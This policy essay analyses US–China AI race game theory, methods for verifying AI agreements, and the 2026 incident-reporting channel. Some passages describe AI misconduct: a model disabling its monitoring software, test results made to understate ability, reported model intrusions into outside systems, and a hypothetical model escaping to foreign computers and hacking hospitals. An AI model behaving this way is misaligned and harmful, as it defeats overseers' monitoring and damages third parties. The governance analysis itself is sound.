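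Even an honest promise may fail if leaders change. Suppose B expects a restrained A to turn aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest show that B will then hold back only if *p* is at most *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>, or 20% in the example. If the risk is 8% a year, the cumulative risk passes that limit in the third year. This assumes the penalty is too small to stop the new leaders.

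This assumes B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. If B instead puts the chance at 40%, it can tolerate up to a 50% chance that A is aggressive, because 40% × 50% = 20%.

A might try to exploit this uncertainty by hiding its progress. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will gain the advantage and a 50% chance that A is aggressive. The combined risk is 15%, so B does not attack. If B then discovers a hidden programme, it might raise its estimates to 60% and 70%, which makes the combined risk 42%. If A had instead been open about the programme and used its promises and deposits to lower B's estimate of the chance that A is aggressive to 30%, the combined risk would have been 18%, still below the limit.

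Some measures meant to reassure rivals would reveal progress. Patell and Guest propose, for example, that the Pentagon could promise to use secret AI-designed weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that this might suggest such weapons were coming and so intensify the competition the promise was meant to calm.

### Would a nuclear power attack over AI?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other's AI programme. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not end a rival's programme, and a strike on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity.

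Their first reason is weakening, since they also note that AI systems already do a crucial part of AI engineering. American analysts have begun to discuss attacks in public. Aliran's *Washington's AI insecurity is edging the world towards catastrophe* (2026), a hostile commentary by Lim Teck Ghee, reports that in September 2026 Jacob Stokes of CNAS urged the US government to consider diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" measures, which is still far from using them.

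Rendall and colleagues see two main ways their doubts could prove wrong. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could more easily become a war if the two countries were also racing to build superintelligence. Uncertainty about each other's AI could lead both sides to expect to win. One side might also enter the crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

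Alternatively, a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The government developing those systems would have a strong motive to hide their progress, but its rival might still find out. Soviet officials had assured Washington that they were sending only defensive weapons to Cuba, but the crisis began after American aircraft photographed nuclear missile sites there.

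## Checking an AI agreement when either side may lie

An agreement to hold back works only if each state believes that the other will probably keep its word, whereas a threat of sabotage is meant to restrain a rival whether it agrees or not. How much trust a state needs depends on what it would lose if the other cheated and how soon it would find out.

### How much trust restraint needs

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes the race self-defeating. A rival that saw defeat coming might attack first. Developers in a hurry might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow their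 own government. The paper concludes that states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which a well-informed state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected its rival to.

Suppose the possible outcomes are worth these amounts to state A:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that B holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A should hold back only if *p* is at least two thirds.

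If A would detect cheating early enough to restart its own programme, holding back alone would be less disastrous, worth perhaps 1.5 instead of 0. A should then hold back if *p* is at least one third.

In general, the threshold is *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*), where *L* is what A loses by holding back if B races, and *G* is what A gains by holding back if B does too. The more dangerous a race would be for everyone, the less trust A needs. Katzke and Futerman's example uses payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which lowers the threshold to one in nine.

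An exposed lie lowers *p*, A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. For example, A might lower its estimate from 75% to 50% after catching B lying about the size of a data centre. Better checks can raise *p* or lower the threshold.

| Situation | A's estimate of *p* | Level A needs | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lie | 75% | 67% | Hold back |
| After the lie | 50% | 67% | Race |
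| After the lie, if A would detect cheating early | 50% | 33% | Hold back |
| After the lie, if an inspection with a 50% chance of catching cheating finds nothing | 67% | 67% | Either |

B can guess that A now trusts it less, which gives B more reason to fear that A will race. Lying about something minor could therefore end an agreement that both sides had meant to keep.

Leaders might instead believe that they could control superintelligence and that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 5 and mutual restraint 4, A should race however much it trusted B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust cannot solve but detection might. If B held back and discovery turned A's secret race into an open one, worth 2, cheating would be worth 5 − 3*d* to A on average, where *d* is the chance of discovery. A would gain nothing by cheating if *d* were at least one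 third.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state may race even if it fears losing control. They imagine American leaders who see a 10% risk of losing control of their own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, they will race. By the same reasoning, they should be willing to stop if inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to below 10%.

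### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors checking for cheating would also see things that could help the rival win a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if they can deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state is tempted to attack.

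Suppose B has ten sites and could cheat at any one of them. It will stay honest only if inspectors are at least 60% likely to catch it, so they must visit at least six sites chosen at random. But each visit raises A's chance of winning a war by two percentage points, and A would be tempted to attack if the total increase exceeded eight points. B can therefore safely open only four sites, and no agreement is possible. Equipment that revealed less to A, halving its military gain from each visit, would let B safely open eight sites. Any number of visits from six to eight would satisfy both sides.

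Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could watch. They did not limit armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military supplies were. In Iraq, thorough inspections would have exposed the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein.

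The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in the 1980s. American negotiators had proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, but officials in Washington realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The negotiators later proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. In 1987 the two countries signed the treaty abolishing medium-range missiles.

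AI is a harder case. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems look alike and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. An inspector looking for a forbidden model in a data centre might also learn about a company's training methods and its work for intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should first agree to give military AI distinct hardware or other markers, which would make any later limits easier to check.

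Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would avoid much of this difficulty. A superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres, and no economy yet depends on such a system. They acknowledge that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

Neutral inspectors could also ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust them, and Coe and Vaynman note that the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

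### What inspectors could check

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement. They judged that states could already verify a joint project with pooled resources. By their estimate, states would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what data centres may compute, and even then their ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons would be limited.

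Each possible check would catch different lies and expose different secrets:

| What to check | Lie it could catch | Secrets it could expose | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | A denial that undeclared sites exist | Locations that an enemy could attack | Yes, for large sites that nobody has tried to hide |
| Chip stocks | An understated total of computing power | Suppliers, reserves and how fast the state could expand | Partly; many existing chips have no known owner |
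| Large training runs | A false account of what a data centre has been doing | Code, data and training methods | Only through intrusive inspection |
| Model tests | A false claim about a model's abilities or safety | The model's weaknesses and the inspectors' test questions | Yes, but outsiders often cannot tell whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Staff interviews | Any lie that employees know about | Anything else they know | Almost; nobody knows how well they would work |

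### Hidden data centres and missing chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program for spotting data centres found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

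Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one suggested hiding place, but it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train the most capable models.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit it has to break. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. If each chip worked at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, about 340 trillion calculations a second, a hidden site would reach those limits in these times:

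| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | 34 days | 3.4 days | 8 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | 11 months | 34 days | 3.4 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> calculations | 93 years | 9 years | 11 months |

Satellites could do little to enforce the lowest limit, since a site too small to stand out could exceed it in five weeks. They could help much more with the highest limit, but that limit would permit far more powerful systems. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs, so states in an agreement would have to lower the limit over time and look for ever smaller sites.

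Chip records offer another way to find hidden computing power. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

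*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. A state could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem nearer only by copying the chip's secret identification key to another device. American officials could first use these checks to enforce export controls, which would test them for a wider agreement.

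### Checking a training run without seeing it

An inspector who could read all of a developer's code and data could check a training run, but would also learn how to repeat it. To avoid this, Harack and colleagues propose that the hardware record short codes during training, computed from the data and software, similar to the hashes that Anthropic published with its Mythos warning. The developer would later load the originals into a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected. A program there would check whether the originals match the codes and whether the run obeyed the rules, and only its verdict would leave the building.

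Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the codes. But nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so A could not be sure that a chip from B had no hidden function. Harack and colleagues therefore also suggest recording the traffic between chips with separate devices. Both states could help make these devices from older, simpler components, perhaps within months. The cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are unknown.

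A truthful record of one training run does not show that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the declared work with measurements such as electricity use. Suppose 10,000 chips run continuously for 30 days, but the declared work accounts for only 70% of their computing time. The undeclared 2.16 million chip-hours are more than three quarters of what DeepSeek needed to train V3.

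Baker and colleagues found that a determined state could probably get round all these technical checks until engineers had improved them considerably. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, in the meantime, inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the same job. But having inspectors on site would make it harder to protect the secrets that the technical methods are designed to keep.

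### Testing models and questioning staff

In the hypothetical case where B asks about A's best model, B could check a false reassurance from A by testing the model. The model switches off its monitoring software in about one trial in 50. B would have a 36% chance of missing this in 50 trials and a 5% chance in 150. B would also have to know what kind of fault to look for.

B would also need to know that it had tested the right model. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a company had evaluated was the one its customers were using. A state could likewise show inspectors a safe model and use a different one. Recorded codes would help here too by showing whether the two models were identical. Developers can also make test results understate a model's ability.

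Even an honest test may not settle whether a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI testing with inspections under the 1987 missile treaty, in which inspectors used physical measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Experts have no equally accepted way to show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

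Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they might reveal lies about things that leave few physical traces, such as secret progress in algorithms. Their success depends on how loyal the staff are. If 6% of a laboratory's staff know about a forbidden project, and each has a 10% chance of revealing it in an interview, 20 random interviews would expose it about 11% of the time, and 100 would expose it about 45% of the time.

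Baker and colleagues recommend combining technical checks, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, so that a state would have to defeat them all. If interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would expose it. In practice, their failures can be related, because a state whose employees are loyal or frightened can defeat all three more easily.

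*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how to check limits on research itself, acknowledges that studies of verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

### Detecting cheating in time

Detection helps only if the other state still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This help fades as the gap closes, so a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up.

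Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. In Gan's example it doubles every six months, so after two years the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Suppose inspectors need four months to notice cheating and the leader needs two more to restart its programme. The leader would then restart six months after the cheating began, which is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late after two years. In the trust dilemma, holding back alone would by then be worth closer to 0 than to 1.5, so each state would need more trust in the other to hold back.

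A shorter catch-up time also means that the two countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months:

| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
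| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

None of these periods is long enough for the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed. The results depend on assumed payoffs. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring reveals, so the real limits could be tighter. An agreement that also restricted new chips should last longer, because the catch-up time would shrink more slowly.

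Responding quickly is dangerous if the alarm is false. Suppose the monitors wrongly accuse an honest state in 5% of three-month periods. Over five years, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64%. If every accusation ended the pause, the pause would probably collapse within five years even if both sides complied. An agreement needs a step between an accusation and the end of the pause, such as an urgent inspection of the suspected site.

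### Would a rival simply cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg predict that China would cheat on an AI treaty, citing past German and Soviet violations as part of their evidence. Another paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that the US government is usually reluctant to act against a partner's cheating because it wants to protect the agreement.

The German case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of failed verification. Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of German forces after the First World War had worked. As the Allies withdrew this supervision in the 1920s, the British worried that they would no longer be able to tell whether Germany was complying. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. Agreeing on penalties in advance might help,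 but a government reluctant to accuse a partner may also be reluctant to punish one.

The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty had inspections, but they had ended 13 years before Washington accused Russia of violating it in 2014. These cases suggest that verification makes cheating harder, and that inspections under an AI agreement should last at least as long as its limits.

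Dodge and Hochberg would prefer to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, but this policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They describe a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips. A government that cannot track chips well enough for a treaty will also struggle to enforce an export ban. But an imperfectly enforced ban may still slow China, while a treaty that China evades might slow only the United States.

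The seriousness of that danger depends on what the treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons matter more when nobody else has any. A ban on superintelligence is like the limit of zero, since one secret success might be decisive. A duty to declare large training runs would be easier to verify adequately, because both states would continue their research and a single undeclared run would probably matter less.

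In *Proving the Negative*, an August article for War on the Rocks, the Canadian AI researcher Mark Daley (2026) supports limited monitoring but warns that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach. Software that can detect a forbidden training run may also reveal a laboratory's schedule from its electricity use and chip failures. The inspected state then has reason to hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain and leads politicians there to demand more access.

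Technical evidence cannot determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The difference mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

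Daley proposes monitoring equipment that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a state has complied, and wants the inspected state to be able to check what data the inspectors keep. Experts from both countries should also test the equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar preparations for the later ban on all nuclear tests, and the work on AI would have to go much faster. Even then, Daley expects states to agree to declare their training runs only if neither thinks a small lead could become permanent. A leading state that thought so would have little reason to warn its rival.

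## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents and other serious incidents. Taking part does not require either country to admit inspectors or slow its AI programme. But the warnings will help only if each government is willing to report its own failures and the other believes the reports.

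### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American and Chinese officials held follow-up talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

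Both sides called the talks "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*. But four attendees later recalled that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). "Constructive" is too vague to be a lie, but outsiders could learn almost nothing from it.

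Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised forum for managing risks.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, and neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command system. China-US Focus, a website on US–China relations, had warned that even parallel statements would be hard to verify. The Geneva talks lapsed after Biden left office.

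President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, reported that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it. The two accounts are therefore compatible, and each government could stress or leave out the talks to suit its audience at home.

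### What each government announced in September

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations. So economic officials had taken over from the diplomats and security officials who led the Geneva talks.

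Four days later Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On the same day Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may have meant only that neither government was proposing binding rules, but anyone who relied on his remark would have misjudged Xi's public position.

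The governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ in small ways:

| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
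| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. The term does not appear in the Chinese statement or in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

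No superintelligence, in the narrower sense that researchers use, was known to exist in 2026. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could therefore argue that it was not an "SI incident" because an ordinary model had caused it.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two leaders still disagreed in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hamper innovation. In October, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for the two countries to discuss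 "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The day after the meeting, Bessent described a more specific understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These commitments differ, because an air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

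Xi's public call for human control is consistent with Bessent's account but much less precise. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the talks, and reports of the summit describe a conversation between the leaders, not a session of the dialogue. Bessent had said the summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

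### What counts as an incident?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing. Neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert.

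Two accidents in 2026 show how hard it will be to set a threshold for reporting incidents. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individual patients. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an American model entered a Chinese government computer during a similar exercise and did no damage, American officials might consider the incident too minor to report, while Chinese officials who found the model there might think it should have been reported.

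Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel for shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Clearly hostile acts by either state would be left to other channels. But officials often cannot tell at first whether an incident is hostile, so they would need to be able to report it before classifying it.

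Logogram also calls for regular exchanges outside emergencies. If governments reported only catastrophes, staff might have to use the channel for the first time during one. Routine reports of minor accidents would give them practice and let each side check some of the other's statements against its own observations. A record of honesty about minor accidents would be weaker evidence that a government would be honest about a major one, because it would then have more to hide.

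The channel also depends on companies, since a government cannot report an accident it does not know about. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element. A California law passed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. Fifteen days would be too long if the other country was already trying to work out who had attacked it.

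### When a model escapes

Suppose state A is testing an AI model, and the model copies itself to rented computers abroad and starts breaking into networks to get more computing power. Some of these networks belong to hospitals and power companies in state B. B's engineers can see which machines the intruder has entered, which tools it used and where some of the traffic came from, but not the laboratory's records. An escaped model may look to them much like a military hacking unit. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has warned that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

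Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI incident is a deliberate attack by A and a 70% chance that it is an accident. B expects A to report a real accident promptly 80% of the time, and to disguise an attack as an accident 10% of the time. If A reports an accident, B's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.56), or 5%. If A is silent, it rises to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%.

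Silence would be less alarming without the channel. If B expected A to stay silent after 95% of accidents, silence would leave B's estimate of the probability of an attack at about 29%. Joining the channel therefore creates a new risk for A, because B may conclude that it is under attack if A's officials are slow to report an accident or the company has not told them about it.

**A full report** would describe what the model was doing, when it escaped, how to recognise it and what A still does not know. B could then search for copies and shut them down. The disadvantage for A is that B would also learn about a weakness in A's safeguards and what A's models can do, which may lead B to speed up its own programme.

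**A report sent three days late** would leave B with 64 times as many machines to clean if the number infected doubled every 12 hours. A may be tempted to wait because first accounts of an accident are often wrong, but it could avoid much of this harm by sending a short alert at once and marking the cause as unknown. It should not say that the model is contained until its engineers have checked.

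**Blaming someone else** would spare A some embarrassment. If A falsely claimed that criminals had stolen the model, B would look for the criminals' servers and might overlook copies that were acting on their own. If A blamed B's hackers, B might suspect that A was preparing an excuse to retaliate.

**Saying nothing** works only if B cannot trace the model. Let *r* be what A loses by reporting, *s* what it loses if B discovers that A hid the accident, *d* the chance of discovery and *h* what A gains from B's help. A does better to report when *r* is less than *ds* + *h*. If *r* is 4, *s* is 10 and *h* is 1, A should report if the chance of discovery is above 30%. A may well do better to report an accident that has already reached B's hospitals, but probably not one that stayed inside A's laboratory. The channel is therefore likely to carry more reports of accidents that have crossed a border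 than of the near misses that could help prevent them.

A government could also abuse the channel by reporting an attack as an accident, or by exaggerating an accident so that its rival shuts down useful data centres. Suppose B catches A disguising an attack and now thinks A would disguise an attack 60% of the time. The table shows B's estimate of the chance that the next incident is an attack, again starting from 30%.

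| What B hears | Before A's deception | After B has discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt report of an accident | 5% | 24% |
| Nothing | 66% | 46% |

If B prepared to retaliate whenever it put the chance of an attack above 20%, a true report would have kept B from preparing before the deception but not afterwards.

### Chernobyl and the unanswered telephones

The closest precedent for a duty to report accidents came from the Soviet Union's failure to report one. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive dust that had not come from their own reactor. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, and did not announce the explosion until that evening.

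That August, Soviet experts gave an international meeting in Vienna a long and apparently frank account. They put most of the blame on the plant's operators and played down faults in the reactor's design, which international experts gave much more weight when they revised their conclusions in 1992. So even a detailed report can mislead about the cause of an accident, which other countries need to know if they run similar systems.

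In September 1986 governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. It settles several points that the AI channel leaves open:

| Question | The 1986 convention |
|---|---|
| What must a state report? | An accident whose radioactive release could matter for safety in another country |
| When? | "Forthwith" |
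| What must it include? | The time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as its likely cause and development |
| Who handles the messages? | Contact points that each state names in advance and keeps available continuously |
| What happens next? | The state must respond promptly to requests for more information, as far as reasonably practicable |

Even so, a government can avoid reporting. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied there had been an accident, and no government reported one. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm health, so the convention may not have required a report.

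Nuclear accidents are also easier to identify from a distance. Investigators can tell from the mixture of radioactive substances in the air that a reactor has failed, and they can use wind data to work out roughly where. An escaped AI model may route its traffic through several countries and leave no comparable evidence of where it came from. B would therefore depend more on A's honesty than Sweden depended on the Soviet Union's.

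American officials have often been unable to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. Lim and Kok cite 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and nobody in Beijing would take Washington's calls. Chinese officials were also slow to respond in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. In 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

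Getting through would not have ensured that China believed the message. The United States said it had bombed the embassy by mistake because it had the wrong location for its target, and China rejected the explanation. An AI channel could fail in the same way if A truthfully reported an accident and B took the report for an excuse.

These failures have several possible causes. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak before their leaders have decided what to say, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. An AI alert would be easier to handle if technical staff could receive it, acknowledge it and begin searching their networks without first agreeing on who was to blame.

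### Can the channel work without trust?

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagreed, arguing that an alert system requires both countries to admit they are vulnerable but not to trust each other. Xiao (2026) likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

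Sun's argument is stronger for some messages than for others. A report that A has lost control of a model is fairly credible, because admitting this embarrasses A and because B can look for the damage itself. A report that A has regained control requires much more trust, because A would want B to believe it even if it were false. B would want evidence, such as a way to recognise the model's activity and proof that A had closed the route it escaped through.

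Several American proposals also assume that distrust will last. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control despite their rivalry, citing recent accidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. Those talks began in 1998 and have continued through many disputes, although China suspended them from 2022 to 2024 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

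Others expect little. A few days before the September summit, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI in May. Harjani thought the two governments could easily set up an alert system but doubted that they would use it effectively, and expected it to do little to reduce competition. Campbell (2026) took a middle view in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*. He thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening on the most dangerous risks.

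The channel may also depend too much on the two presidents. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva talks did not continue after a change of president. In September, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw signs of something more durable. He points to the emphasis on regular contact between officials and on crisis management in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

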